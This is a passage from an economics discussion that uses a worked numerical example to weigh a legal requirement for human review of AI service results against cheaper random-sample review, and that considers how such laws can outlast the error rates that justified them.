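A requirement to review every result can help some customers while pricing out others. Suppose an AI service costs $1 without a reviewer and $10 with one, and has 1,000 customers. An error would cost 700 of them $500 each, but they don't realise they need a review. The other 300 want only a rough answer, worth $5 to each of them, and would lose nothing from an error.

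At a 4% error rate, the review costs each of the 700 $9 and saves them $12 on average, for a total gain of $2,100. The 300 leave because they won't pay $10 for something worth $5 to them. Each loses the $4 benefit they used to get, for a total loss of $1,200. The requirement therefore does $900 more good than harm.

If a better model then cuts the error rate to 1%, the review saves the 700 customers only $3 each, and on net they lose $4,200 in total. The others still lose $1,200, so the law now leaves customers $5,400 worse off overall. In this example, the requirement is worth having only while the error rate is above about 3.6%.

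Legislators rarely update a law as quickly as companies update AI. New Jersey had a plausible safety reason to ban self-service petrol more than seventy years ago, and the ban is still in force. A law requiring human review could include an expiry date or let a regulator relax the requirement when independent tests show that reviewers no longer catch enough errors. Companies would push the regulator to relax it early, so the regulator would need its own evidence about errors.

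Requiring every company to review a random 5% of its results would avoid much of the cost. At $9 a review, the price in the example would rise from $1 to $1.45, and all 300 customers who wanted a rough answer would stay. As with the prescription renewals, the sample would miss most isolated mistakes but could reveal a fault that affected many customers.
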